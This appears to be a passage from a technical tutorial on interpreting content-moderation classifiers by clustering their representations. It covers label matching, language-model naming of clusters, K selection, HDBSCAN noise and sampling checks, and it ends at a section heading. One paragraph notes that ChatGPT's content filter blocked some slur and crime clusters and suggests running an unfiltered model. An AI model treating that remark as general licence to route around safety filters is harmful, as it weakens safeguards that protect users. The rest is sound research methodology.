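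Matching works better when the labels cover nearly everything in the data. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied matching to CodeBERT, a relative of BERT for computer code. Software can label every token of code because programming languages have a strict grammar, and 328 of 350 clusters passed the 90% rule. The threshold mattered little, with 332 clusters matching at 85% and 314 at 95%. It mattered more after CodeBERT was fine-tuned to recognise programming languages, with 308 matching at 85% and 273 at 95%.

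A moderation team could take its labels from its policy categories, a list of slurs, or the names of groups that comments target. But common labels pass the 90% rule too easily. In the test set that Dhara and Sheth used, 92% of the comments were non-toxic, so a large random selection of comments would usually get the label "non-toxic". An analyst therefore has to compare a label's share of a cluster with its share of the whole dataset.

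### A language model writes the name

Language models can propose names that aren't on a predefined list. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, had ChatGPT name clusters of the same kind. Human judges found 90.7% of the names acceptable, though they called about a quarter of those imprecise. ChatGPT tended to name clusters by meaning even when the members mainly shared a form, such as a suffix. Its content filter also blocked some clusters that were about crime or contained slurs. A moderation team most needs names for clusters like these, so it may have to run a model without such a filter.

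The name a model gives a cluster depends on the information in the prompt. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o only a list of tokens, it labelled the symbol "<" as an opening bracket, although the symbol marked a type constraint in the code. After they added the surrounding code, worked examples and clarifications, a single expert judged 95.8% of the labels acceptable.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) describes a recent version of the procedure. A language model names each cluster in two to six words, based on the cluster's most frequent tokens, four passages in which they occur, and the words the studied model most often predicts next. A separate prompt asks whether the concept is semantic, syntactic, mixed or unclear. The paper calls the names "hypotheses for inspection" and does not use them to measure cluster quality.

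A rating of "acceptable" does not show whether a name distinguishes a cluster from its neighbours. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) includes a stricter test. For each of 64 clusters of texts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet received examples from near the centroid and counterexamples from neighbouring clusters, and wrote a title, a description and rules for what to include and exclude. It then had to match new texts to clusters using only the descriptions. It chose correctly 56% of the time, against 1.6% by chance. The names were informative, but 44% of the texts went to the wrong cluster because of vague names, overlapping clusters or mistakes by the model.

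Labels look much better on an easier test. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), two people chose the label for each of 50 clusters from four options, three of them taken at random from other clusters. They agreed on 38. A label as vague as "abusive comments" could pass such a test if the other options were about sport and cooking.

### Several properties, or two concepts merged

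Suppose a cluster contains comments that threaten journalists. One reader calls it "threats" and another "attacks on the press". Both are right because every comment has both properties, so the solution is to use both labels. Dalvi and colleagues' scheme allows for this. It gives a cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of a sentence separate labels for the country, the sport, the type of name and the position in the sentence.

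In a cluster that mixes threats with news reports of violence, most members fit one name or the other, and few fit both. The analyst can raise $K$, or look one level down in the tree, to see whether the two groups separate. If they do, splitting the cluster is usually better than finding a broader name. "Violence" would cover all the members, but a policy that removes threats and allows news reports depends on the distinction. If the groups stay mixed at every $K$, the classifier may not separate them at that layer, which a developer would want to know.

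An analyst can tell the two cases apart by labeling a random sample of the cluster's members for each property separately. If 95% are threats and 95% concern journalists, the properties occur together. If half are threats and the other half are news reports, the cluster combines two concepts.

When properties always occur together in the data, such as being a threat and being about a journalist, the analyst can't tell from the labels which one led the algorithm to group the comments. To find out, the analyst can collect threats against other people and harmless comments about journalists, and check which of them the algorithm assigns to the cluster. If it assigns only threats against journalists, the cluster's concept is the combination of the two properties.

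Sajjad and colleagues found that a combination of three existing labels could explain most of the clusters that had failed the 90% rule. One cluster mixed the names of countries with related adjectives, so neither "place" nor "adjective" reached 90%. But combining labels also makes a match easier to find. With 50 labels there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and some will fit a cluster by chance. A combination is more convincing if it also describes new comments that the algorithm assigns to the same cluster.

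### Concepts without a word

Some groups of comments share a trait that has no established name. For example, a classifier might group comments that pretend to worry about someone to frighten them, such as "I'd hate for anything to happen to your kids". Readers might suggest "threats", "sarcasm" or "comments about family", but none of these quite fits.

If a cluster captures a real concept, people should be able to recognise it without naming it. The analyst can show them 20 members of the cluster and ask which new comments belong with them. If people agree with each other and with the clustering, the cluster has a consistent meaning, and the analyst can write a definition with examples and rules for borderline cases. If they sort the comments at random, coining a new term for the cluster will not help.

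Language models may find descriptions that people miss. Mousi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable, and it named 21 of them. Some of these names may identify real patterns that take specialist knowledge to recognize. Others may be persuasive but false, since a fluent model can find a theme in almost any list. Asking someone to match new cluster members to the names would show which names are accurate.

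Dalvi and colleagues also accept that a model could learn relations between words that people cannot understand. An analyst cannot distinguish such a relation from an accident of the clustering by reading the cluster. A cluster that reappears across different samples of comments is less likely to be an accident, even if nobody can say what its members have in common.

### Form mistaken for content

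A reader who sees "IDIOT", "SHUT UP" and "GET LOST" in one cluster will probably call it "insults", but the classifier may have grouped the comments because they are short and in capital letters. People and language models both tend to name clusters by content. Dalvi and colleagues told their annotators to look for meaning first, and Mousi and colleagues report that ChatGPT did the same without being instructed to.

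When a cluster contains short insults written in capitals, an analyst can test the effects of form and content separately by changing one and keeping the other. Form matters if the insults leave the cluster when rewritten in lower case, or if "HAPPY BIRTHDAY" joins it. Content matters if long, polite-looking insults in lower case also fall into the cluster. If both matter, the name has to include both, for example "short insults in capitals".

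Sharma and colleagues similarly changed the appearance of computer programs without changing what the programs did, and measured how far the clusters changed, on a scale where 0 means no change. Renaming variables gave a score of about 0.33, and reordering statements gave up to 0.47. A score of 0.33 is a considerable change for an edit that leaves the program's behaviour the same, though Sharma and colleagues regard the clusters as robust.

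A formal label such as "capitalised words" can be accurate but miss what the words in a cluster mean. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that matched a capitalisation label consisted of names of people, places or organisations. In moderation, a cluster of comments with many exclamation marks could likewise consist mostly of threats.

### Slurs used and slurs quoted

A comment that attacks someone with a slur can easily share a cluster with a complaint about that comment that only mentions the slur, because both contain the word. The obvious name for that cluster, "slurs", hides the difference between using the word and mentioning it, which decides whether a comment should stay up.

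Classifiers often fail to make this distinction. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested them on harmful statements paired with replies that reject them, often by repeating part of the statement. The longest run of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and GPT-4 flagged 9%.

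Language models that name clusters can make the same mistake. When asked directly whether a text used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 mistook 20% of mentions for uses. Newer models may do better, but an analyst who relies on one to name a cluster of slurs still needs to check some members by hand.

Pairs made up of a statement and a reply that quotes it also show what a cluster contains. If both usually fall into the same cluster, it groups comments by their wording. If they usually fall into different clusters, the representations separate use from mention, and the clusters can have separate names. If they stay together even after the analyst splits the cluster, an accurate name would be "comments containing slurs, used or quoted".

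Alternatively, the replies may be hostile themselves. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) tested this on replies that opposed hate speech and had received high toxicity scores. The researchers removed quoted passages, replaced common slurs with the word "person" and scored the replies again. The average scores barely changed, so quoted slurs were not the main cause. An analyst can edit the replies in a cluster the same way, and if they stay in the cluster, "quoted slurs" is the wrong name for it.

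### Disagreement about what counts as harm

People may agree on what the comments in a cluster have in common but disagree about whether they are harmful. For example, everyone might recognise a cluster as jokes about a religion, but some would call it "religious hatred" and others "satire". Splitting the cluster would not settle the disagreement. The analyst can choose a descriptive name, such as "jokes about religion", and report separately how many people consider the comments harmful.

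*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators and suggests that the models have trouble with the same texts that divide people. In the studies where the annotators were more reliable, the models' average agreement with one annotator was about 0.89 on texts where two other annotators agreed, and 0.66 where they disagreed. Part of this drop would occur with any judge, because the remaining annotator is also less predictable on texts that divide people. Still, asking a stronger model may not resolve the ambiguity, since the cause may lie in the text or in the definition of harm.

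Datasets with several ratings per comment, such as Civil Comments, help to show whether a cluster is ambiguous because raters disagree or because it mixes harmful and harmless comments. Suppose the average toxicity score in a cluster is 0.5. If most comments score near 0.5, raters disagree about the individual comments. If half score near 1 and half near 0, raters mostly agree, and the cluster is a mixture.

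When raters disagree about whether a comment fits a cluster's name, graded membership is more accurate than a yes-or-no label. It scores how well the comment fits, using a measure such as the share of people who think it does. Graded membership also suits concepts with no sharp boundary, such as threats. "You'll regret this" fits "threats" less well than "I will find you and hurt you", and a single cut-off would hide that difference.

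### When to report no name

Names often describe the centre of a cluster better than its edges. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-4.1 four sentences from one cluster and an intruder from another. GPT-4.1 found the intruder 94.6% of the time when the four sentences came from near the centroid, but 77.4% of the time when they were chosen at random from the cluster. In one error, a sentence shared its cluster's topic but expressed the opposite sentiment. A moderation cluster could similarly mix attacks on immigrants with defences of them.

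Annotators should see a random sample of a cluster's members as well as the most typical ones. If a name fits only the typical members, the analyst can limit it to those and report how many members it leaves out. A very large cluster may look varied just because of its size, so variety alone is not a reason to leave it unnamed.

Some clusters will still have no name after these checks, and a method needs a way to record that. Sharma and colleagues gave 21 clusters the label "Unclear Behavioral Role". *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to summarise each cluster, then marks the cluster as incoherent if typical members do not support the summary. The method can then remove it. Removal would be a mistake when explaining a classifier, because the unnamed cluster may contain many flagged comments. Reporting the cluster as "no name",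 with the number of comments and how many the classifier flagged, avoids making the explanation look more complete than it is.

### Comparing clusters with a harm taxonomy

A platform may hope that the clusters correspond to its policy categories. The usual measure of such a match is the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It looks at every pair of items and asks whether two groupings agree on it, by putting both items together or by keeping them apart. The Rand index (RI) is the share of pairs on which they agree, and the ARI corrects it for chance in the same way as kappa:

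$$\text{ARI} = \frac{\text{RI} - E[\text{RI}]}{1 - E[\text{RI}]}$$

where $E[\text{RI}]$ is the value expected for random groupings with groups of the same sizes. Identical groupings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

In the K-means example with six invented comments, $K=2$ put two threats and a news report in one cluster, and two slurs and a complaint quoting a slur in the other. Suppose the policy has three categories: threats, slurs and permitted comments, which include the news report and the complaint. The clusters and the policy categories agree on 10 of the 15 pairs of comments, so the RI is 0.67. Chance alone would give 0.56, so the ARI is only 0.24. With $K=3$, the news report gets its own cluster and the ARI rises to 0.44, so the score depends partly on the analyst's choice of $K$.

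Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, made such a comparison for 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. For each kind, they trained linear probes on the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using 10 harmful prompts and a baseline of 10 harmless ones. A probe learns a weight vector, a direction in which harmful and harmless prompts differ. Shah and colleagues then ran K-means on the 55 weight vectors at each of the model's 32 layers and compared the clusters with the broader categories in the dataset. The match was no better than chance, with a mean ARI of about 0.0003 and a maximum of 0.072.

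For comparison, *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) used the ARI to compare automatic and human groupings of errors in machine-written text. K-means scored 0.44 on synthetic data, but on real data it scored only 0.05 and the best language model scored 0.17. Low scores are thus common when clusters are compared with human categories, but a mean of 0.0003 is far lower than any of these.

The result may mean that the clusters are poor, and the design of the experiment supports this reading. All the probes learned to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones, and none had to separate one kind of harm from another, so they could succeed by detecting whatever the harmful prompts had in common. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation that Shah and colleagues measured in the weight vectors. That left K-means little information for telling scams from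 weapons, and with 10 prompts per kind of harm, much of what was left may have been noise.

The highest-scoring words also suggest that the probes were not specific to their subjects. Nine of the top ten words for the weapons probe at layer 16 were also among the top ten for the data theft probe at layer 19. The shared words included "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", which have no obvious connection with either subject.

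The other reading is that the model divides harm differently from the taxonomy. This is plausible in general because people write policies for moderators to enforce, while a network learns whatever divisions help with its training task. Training a classifier only on "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels doesn't reward it for separating threats from insults. It might separate open abuse from hinted abuse, or attacks on the reader from attacks on a group. Such clusters could be readable and stable and still have an ARI near zero against the taxonomy.

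Shah and colleagues' result does not show that this happened, because they clustered the probes' weights. The model's own representations of the prompts could still form groups that match the taxonomy. When the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so the activations contained information about harm that the original weight vectors had missed. A better test would cluster the representations of many more prompts, or train probes to separate each kind of harm from the others. If the clusters then stayed the same across samples and people could name them, a low ARI would be good evidence that the model divides harm in its own way.

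### Training a classifier to have readable concepts

A developer can also train a new classifier whose concepts are easier to name than the clusters in an existing one. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called ECO-Concept, which adds 20 trainable concept vectors to a RoBERTa encoder. The vectors compete for the words in a text, so that each word belongs mainly to one or a few concepts. The classifier adds up how strongly each concept responds and classifies the text from those 20 totals alone.

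After the first round of training, GPT-4o looks at the ten texts in which a concept responds most strongly. It either summarises the concept or answers "No relation found". A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, then reads the summary and highlights the words in other texts that should belong to the concept. Further training reduces the difference between these highlights and the concept's actual responses:

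$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{com}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\beta_m\,\overline{\lVert A_m - S_m\rVert^2}$$

where $M$ is the number of concepts, $A_m$ contains the responses of concept $m$ to the words in a text, $S_m$ contains the highlights, and the bar is an average over texts. The weight $\beta_m$ is larger for concepts that matter more to the verdicts. If GPT-4o found no relation, $S_m$ is zero, so training weakens the concept.

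On seven datasets, between 60% and 85% of the resulting concepts had a clear meaning, compared with 35% to 65% for Cockatiel, a method that extracts concepts from an existing classifier. People asked to find the intruder among four examples succeeded in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% by chance. The method classified text about as accurately as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. The datasets covered reviews, news, false claims on Twitter and citations in scientific papers, so the method has not yet been shown to work on harmful content, where much depends on hints and quotation.

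ECO-Concept changes the model it explains. The encoder feeds a new classifier, and feedback from GPT-4o alters the concepts this classifier uses. Even if the new classifier is as accurate as the original, it can't replace the original in an explanation, because two classifiers can both be right on 94% of film reviews while using different concepts and making different mistakes. If a platform removed a comment using its old classifier, the concepts of a newly trained one cannot explain that removal.

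A platform could instead deploy the new classifier and explain its future decisions. The 20 totals would then be guaranteed to contribute to every verdict, unlike clusters from an existing model. Their names could still be wrong. The encoder mixes information between words, so a concept that responds to "back" and is named "body parts" might also carry information about a threat elsewhere in the comment. Training also favours concepts that GPT-4o can summarise. If the best signal for some kind of abuse has no simple description, the method will tend to suppress that signal, and the classifier may become less accurate on that abuse even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

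## Very large and very small clusters

Some kinds of harmful content are much more common than others. For *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) collected 7.36 million posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as pornography in 2025, but only 11,640 that it had labelled as threats. Clusters of harmful content can also differ greatly in size. A very large cluster may group varied comments under a vague name such as "rude comments". A very small one may contain copies of a single post, examples of a rare and serious harm, or posts that fit no other cluster.

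### How the algorithm changes the sizes

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size even when the real groups are very unequal. Researchers call this the uniform effect. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) illustrates it with an example in which the centroids crowd together in the largest group.

This happens because K-means minimises the total squared error, and a large group contributes much of that error. Suppose that 10,000 ordinary complaints form a bell-shaped cloud with a variance of 1 along its widest direction, and that 50 threats lie 10 units away in another direction. Giving the threats their own centroid reduces the error by about $50 \times 10^2 = 5{,}000$. Using that centroid to split the complaints in half reduces it by about 0.64 per complaint, or 6,400. With $K=2$, K-means can therefore reach a lower error by splitting the complaints and grouping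 the threats with one of the halves. With 100 threats, a separate centroid would reduce the error by about 10,000, and the threats would get their own cluster.

*Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (Slabbert, Malan and Kamper, 2026) compared clustering methods on recordings of English speech containing 8,372 different words, a few very common and most rare. K-means produced clusters of nearly equal size. It scored 88 out of 100 for the similarity of sounds within a cluster, but only 26 for keeping occurrences of the same word together, because it split them across many clusters. Average linkage, which repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest average distance between their members, scored 91 for similarity and 53 for keeping words together. In moderation, K-means could similarly split one common type of insult across many clusters, making it look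 like dozens of separate concepts.

Ward's method also depends on size. At the same distance, merging two clusters of 100 comments adds 100 times as much error as merging two single comments, so small clusters tend to merge early. Single linkage doesn't account for size, and joins two clusters if any member of one is close to any member of the other. *Clustering* (2018) points out that this can produce extreme differences in size.

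### Choosing K

Clusters combine different concepts if $K$ is too low (under-clustering) and split concepts into fragments if it is too high (over-clustering). Dalvi and colleagues chose $K=1{,}000$ for their 210,000 tokens to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 tokens or fewer than five different words. Since no remaining word occurred more than ten times, a cluster with more than 1,000 tokens would have contained more than 100 different words, and one with fewer than five different words would have contained at most 40 tokens.

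These limits are rules of thumb for one dataset. Annotators found that about three quarters of the neighbouring clusters they judged made sense when merged, so a lower $K$ might also have produced readable clusters.

Dalvi and colleagues tried two standard ways of choosing $K$, the elbow and silhouette criteria, and found neither reliable. For the elbow criterion, an analyst plots the squared error against $K$ and looks for the point where the curve flattens. Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, shows that such curves look much the same whether or not the data contains clusters. For example, points spread evenly along a line contain no groups, but the curve still has an obvious bend because two clusters leave 25% of the original error, three leave 11% and four leave 6%.

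The silhouette criterion compares each item's average distance to the members of its own cluster with its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. In Schubert's tests, selecting the number of clusters by this criterion gave four for evenly spread data and three for a single bell-shaped cloud. K-means always returns exactly $K$ clusters, even when the data have no separate groups.

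Even when the data contains real groups, more than one $K$ can be reasonable. On data that Schubert generated from 25 overlapping groups, $K=8$ captured the main structure and $K=25$ gave the finest division. A developer who wants an overview of a classifier might prefer a smaller $K$, and one looking for a rare type of threat might prefer a larger one.

The effect on the model's output does not necessarily show how many clusters to use either. Yu and colleagues tried codebooks with 200, 400 and 800 entries on a news classifier. When they removed the assigned concept's direction from the decision representation, the average change in confidence was 0.720, 0.729 and 0.712 respectively. An analyst could use these figures to justify any of the three codebooks, although average cluster size would differ by a factor of up to four.

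### Diversity within and between clusters

Diversity within a cluster is how much its members differ from each other. One measure is the mean pairwise distance,

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert$$

where $n$ is the number of members and $h_i$ is the vector of member $i$. In the earlier example with six invented comments and $K=2$, this distance is 1.75 in the cluster with the threats and the news report, and 1.14 in the cluster with the slurs.

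Diversity between clusters is how much they differ from one another. A simple measure is the distance between their centroids, which is 5.43 in the example. Small clusters often have little internal diversity but differ greatly from each other. One may consist of copies of an advertisement and another of threats to publish someone's address. Combining them all as "other" would hide these differences.

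Mean pairwise distance can fail to reveal a minority in a large cluster. Suppose that 95% of the members are insults and 5% are threats, and that the distance between two comments is 1 if they are of the same kind and 3 otherwise. Only 9.5% of pairs combine an insult with a threat, so the mean is 1.19, not much more than the mean of 1 in a cluster of insults alone.

If the comments have labels, label entropy is another measure of internal diversity:

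$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of members with label $c$. The entropy is 0 if all members have the same label and 1 if two labels are equally common. It can only detect differences that the labels record. A cluster of threats and slurs has an entropy of 0 if the only label is "toxic". The same formula can measure how widely a concept is scattered, if $p_c$ is instead the share of all threats that fall into cluster $c$.

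The share of distinct texts shows how much of a cluster consists of copies. Singh and colleagues found 210,516 posts with Bluesky's "takedown" label, but only 31,129 (15%) remained after they removed duplicates. If they had kept the duplicates, an algorithm might have formed large, dense clusters around a few messages that users had posted thousands of times.

Together, these measures help to distinguish small clusters that look alike in a list of sizes:

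| Contents of a small cluster | Distinct texts | Distance between members | Distance to nearest other centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one post | few | very short | varies |
| A rare harm | many | short | often long |
| A fragment of a larger group | many | short | short |
| Leftovers | many | long | varies |

The table is only a guide. Someone still has to read a cluster before dismissing it as a fragment, because politely worded threats may lie close to ordinary comments.

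### When software removes small clusters

Some software discards small clusters before an analyst can see them. One example is e-means, a fast version of K-means in the FAISS software library. As originally designed, it regularly removes the centroids of clusters with less than a tenth of the average number of members and reuses those centroids to split larger clusters.

*Two Counterexamples for e-means* (2026) illustrates the problem using ten points at 1, ten at 3 and one at 14. Ordinary K-means with $K=2$ puts its centroids at 2 and 14, with a total squared error of 20. The e-means algorithm removes the centroid at 14 because its cluster is too small, and ends with centroids at 1 and 4. This raises the error to 110 and puts the isolated point in a cluster with the points at 3.

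Weiss (2026), in *Small Is Not Dead*, changed the rule so that the software removes a small cluster's centroid only if it is also close to another centroid. In a test with 20 groups of 2,000 points and three distant groups of 80, the original rule removed the centroids of all three distant groups in each of ten runs. The changed rule kept all three in every run. But on three datasets of embeddings, the added condition never prevented a removal, which suggests that the small clusters there were redundant. Small clusters in a classifier's vectors could be distinct or redundant, so an analyst should run the clustering with and without the removal step.

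In November 2026, FAISS adopted a rule that compares the estimated loss from removing one centroid with the gain from splitting another cluster. *Revive What Pays* (Weiss, 2026) found that this rule underestimated the loss by a factor of 10 to 100 for clusters whose centroids had received few points. Rare harms are most likely to be in these clusters.

### Noise and unused codes

Density-based methods do not have to put every comment in a cluster. The widely used HDBSCAN finds regions where many vectors lie close together and labels the rest "noise". The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of $K$. The term "noise" is misleading in moderation, because an unusual threat with no close neighbours may be labelled this way.

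The share of documents that HDBSCAN leaves unassigned as noise depends heavily on how they are turned into vectors. In *Triples and Knowledge-Infused Embeddings for Clustering and Classification of Scientific Documents* (2026), this share ranged from 4% to nearly 74%. The researchers suspected that the documents formed a continuous cloud without clear gaps.

Analysts can also reduce the noise through their choice of settings. *Negative Ties Highlight Hidden Extremes in Social Media Polarization* (2025) used settings that gave few outliers and a reasonable number of topics. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, HDBSCAN left 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts unassigned. The researchers then moved each of these to the nearest topic, which reduced the noise to zero. Because the topics then included many texts that the algorithm had excluded,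 a reader needs the original noise share to judge how well the topic names fit.

Vector quantization can have the opposite problem, clusters with no members. In *Beyond Stationarity*, Lu, Koyun and colleagues (2026) use the term "codebook collapse" for cases where a large fraction of the codebook entries remain unused during training. Yu and colleagues' method relocates unused entries, and 398 of its 400 entries were in use for toxic comments with a Qwen model. Some small clusters may therefore exist because the algorithm placed an entry on an unusual comment.

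A codebook can also be in full use but very uneven. *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) recommends reporting the share of entries in use together with a measure of evenness. A common measure is perplexity,

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Bigr)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of vectors assigned to entry $k$. Ten equally used entries give a perplexity of 10. If nearly all vectors go to one entry, the perplexity is close to 1, even if each of the others receives a few.

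### Clusters of labelled posts on Bluesky

Singh and colleagues used HDBSCAN to find out what kinds of posts Bluesky's moderation service had labelled. The service combines automated image classification with human review. It usually labelled pornography within seconds, while the median delay for threats was almost 11 days.

For each label, the researchers used a general-purpose embedding model to turn text, images and video into vectors with 2,048 entries, then reduced each vector to five entries before clustering. They used random samples of 300,000 posts for the two most common labels.

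The clusters describe the output of moderation, not the internals of a classifier. The embedding model had no access to Bluesky's classifiers, and human moderators applied many of the labels. The clusters also omit harmful posts that the service missed. In a separate random sample of 1,000 posts, the researchers judged 27 to be harmful, and the service had labelled only 6 of them.

The noise shares varied widely, as these eight of the 13 labels show:

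| Label | Posts clustered | Minimum cluster size | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | 300,000 | 4,815 | 53.0% |
| Rude | 214,001 | 2,706 | 49.2% |
| Self-harm | 10,169 | 139 | 35.0% |
| Intolerant | 36,023 | 299 | 22.9% |
| Threat | 10,958 | 222 | 20.5% |
| Graphic media | 93,313 | 1,164 | 18.5% |
| Takedown | 31,129 | 674 | 2.8% |
| Warn | 2,006 | 107 | 0.0% |

Across all 13 labels, HDBSCAN left 40% of the posts unassigned, and the researchers excluded these from their analysis of themes. They interpret the differences between labels as a sign that some labels cover more varied material. That may be partly true, but they also chose the settings separately for each label, using a score that favors dense, well-separated clusters, so the figures don't show that rude posts are more varied than threats.

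The minimum cluster size also limited what the study could find. A type of threat with fewer than 222 posts could not form its own cluster. For pornography, the minimum was 1.6% of the sample, equivalent to about 118,000 posts in the full collection. Someone looking for a rare type of abuse would have to search the noise and the larger clusters.

Still, the clusters exposed some errors. One cluster of posts labelled as self-harm contained an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back, which users had shared to protest against the erasure of slavery's history. Bluesky applies this label mostly automatically, so the cluster gives its developers a specific type of false alarm to investigate.

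A language model named the clusters after reading samples of up to about 385 posts from each. Three annotators then rated the names of 31 randomly chosen clusters from seven labels. The average rating was 4.58 out of 5, and 92.5% of the individual ratings were 4 or 5. But the annotators saw at most ten posts per cluster, together with the model's summary, and the sampling favoured posts that HDBSCAN had assigned with high confidence. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the names suit typical posts, but much weaker evidence that they suit the rest of each cluster.

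### How many members to read

Suppose that 20% of a large cluster named "insults" consists of something else. If an analyst reads $n$ members at random, the chance of missing every exception is

$$(1-0.2)^n$$

With ten readings, an analyst has about an 11% chance of wrongly concluding that a cluster like this one contains only insults. An analyst who checked ten such clusters would make this mistake about once on average.

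The same formula gives the largest share of exceptions that is still plausible after a clean sample. If all $n$ readings fit the name, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a reviewer reads ten examples from a cluster and finds no exceptions, the upper limit on the cluster's share of exceptions is still 26%, at 95% confidence. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 examples with no exceptions, and getting it below 1% takes 299. If one of the ten examples is an exception, the limit rises to 39%.

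These figures apply only if every member of the cluster is equally likely to be selected, so they do not apply to ten comments taken from near the centroid or to ten copies of the same comment. Having three people read the same ten comments makes the judgement of those comments more reliable, but it adds no information about the rest of the cluster.

Small clusters need fewer readings. If four of a cluster's 20 members are exceptions, reading ten different members misses all four only 4% of the time. For a cluster this small, it may be simplest to read every member.

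### Drawing clusters or drawing comments

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comments in 100 clusters. Five of the clusters contain 1,620 comments each, which together make up 81% of the dataset, and the other 95 contain 20 each.

Small clusters contain just 19% of the data, but make up 95% of a random sample of ten clusters on average. There is a 58% chance that such a sample includes none of the five large clusters. An analyst may then report that all the clusters were clear after seeing only 2% of the comments.

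If the analyst instead draws ten comments at random, about eight will come from the large clusters, and the chance of including a comment from any given small cluster is only 2%. Even with 100 comments, that chance is 18%, so a rare type of threat would probably go unnoticed.

Dalvi and colleagues drew clusters at random and found that 87.1% were meaningful, which is a share of clusters, not tokens. If the meaningless clusters were larger than average, the share of tokens in meaningful clusters would be lower. An evaluation can cover both large and small clusters by sampling them separately, then weighting the results by size to estimate a share of all comments.

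### Splitting large clusters

An analyst who finds a large cluster with a vague name can run K-means with $K=2$ on its members, then split either part again if it is still too varied. Unlike raising $K$ for the whole dataset, this leaves the other clusters unchanged.

The main drawback of splitting clusters is the extra reading. Splitting 64 clusters in half three times produces 512. If all of these are large, reading 59 comments from each means reading 30,208 comments, compared with 3,776 before the splits. In a dataset of 9,000 comments, the 512 clusters would have fewer than 18 comments each on average, and many patterns in them could be accidental.

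K-means will also divide a cluster that contains only one concept. Splitting a single bell-shaped cloud removes about 64% of the squared error along its widest direction, so a large fall in error does not prove there were two groups. The widest direction may reflect the length of comments rather than their content. A better test is whether readers can sort new comments into the two halves more accurately than chance.

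If an early split divides a small group of threats between two clusters, further splitting cannot reunite them. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) partly avoids this problem by starting with a large $K$ and merging clusters afterwards. In its example with one large group and two small ones, K-means with $K=3$ failed to recover the groups. With $K=6$, it found both small groups and divided the large one into four clusters, each containing only members of that group. The method then merges clusters that probably belong together and leaves isolated small ones alone. The analyst has to decide how similar two clusters must be before merging them, and a threshold that is too low will put the threats back in a cluster with the insults.

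## Testing whether a cluster has a part in the decision

A cluster can have a clear name and a sensible size without affecting the classifier's verdicts. To show that a cluster named "threats" does affect them, an analyst has to change what the vectors encode about threats and check whether the score changes.

### Present but unused

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that a representation contains from information that later computations use. If a probe can tell threats from slurs at layer 8, the information is present there, but the classifier may never use it.

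In *The Objective Decides* (2026), researchers trained a network to predict the next state of a physical system, and a linear probe could read the system's energy from the activations almost perfectly. Setting the energy direction to other realistic values changed the network's next prediction no more than altering a matched random direction did. With a different training objective, the same direction did affect the predictions.

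Language models also carry information that they don't use. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one.

A layer can also affect a model's answer when probes find little relevant information in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could decode the count from the vectors for the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer, although probes found little information about the count there. An analyst therefore can't rule out a layer just because a probe performs badly on it.

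In an encoder classifier, some clusters can't affect the decision. The score depends only on the classification token's last-layer vector, so a cluster of last-layer word vectors has no influence, even if every word in it is a slur. Word vectors in earlier layers can affect the decision, because later layers mix them into the classification token's vector.

### From a prediction to a cluster

LACOAT uses Integrated Gradients to pick the tokens that account for half of the attribution in a new comment, then shows the clusters that contain their vectors. For example, if "back" has 35% of the attribution, "watch" has 20%, and no other token has more than 10%, LACOAT presents the clusters for "back" and "watch" as the explanation.

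A token's attribution doesn't show whether its cluster affects the score. A high attribution for "back" suggests that the score depends on the vector for "back", but that vector contains information about the word's meaning, its position and the rest of the comment. Even if the vector falls into a cluster of body parts, the score may depend on something else in it, such as the hint of a threat.

In the last layer of a fine-tuned encoder, the attribution step can only pick the classification token. Yu and colleagues checked how often the vector with the most attribution belonged to a cluster dominated by the predicted class. For the RoBERTa toxicity classifier, this happened 99.7% of the time at the last layer. Nearly all clusters in that layer consist of one class, so the result mainly confirms that the clusters agree with the classifier's predictions. For Llama 2, whose clusters are more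 mixed, the figure was 44.3%.

Annotators also said that the cluster helped them understand the prediction for 44 of 50 test examples. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but showing that they are faithful requires a test on the model itself.

### Removing a cluster's direction

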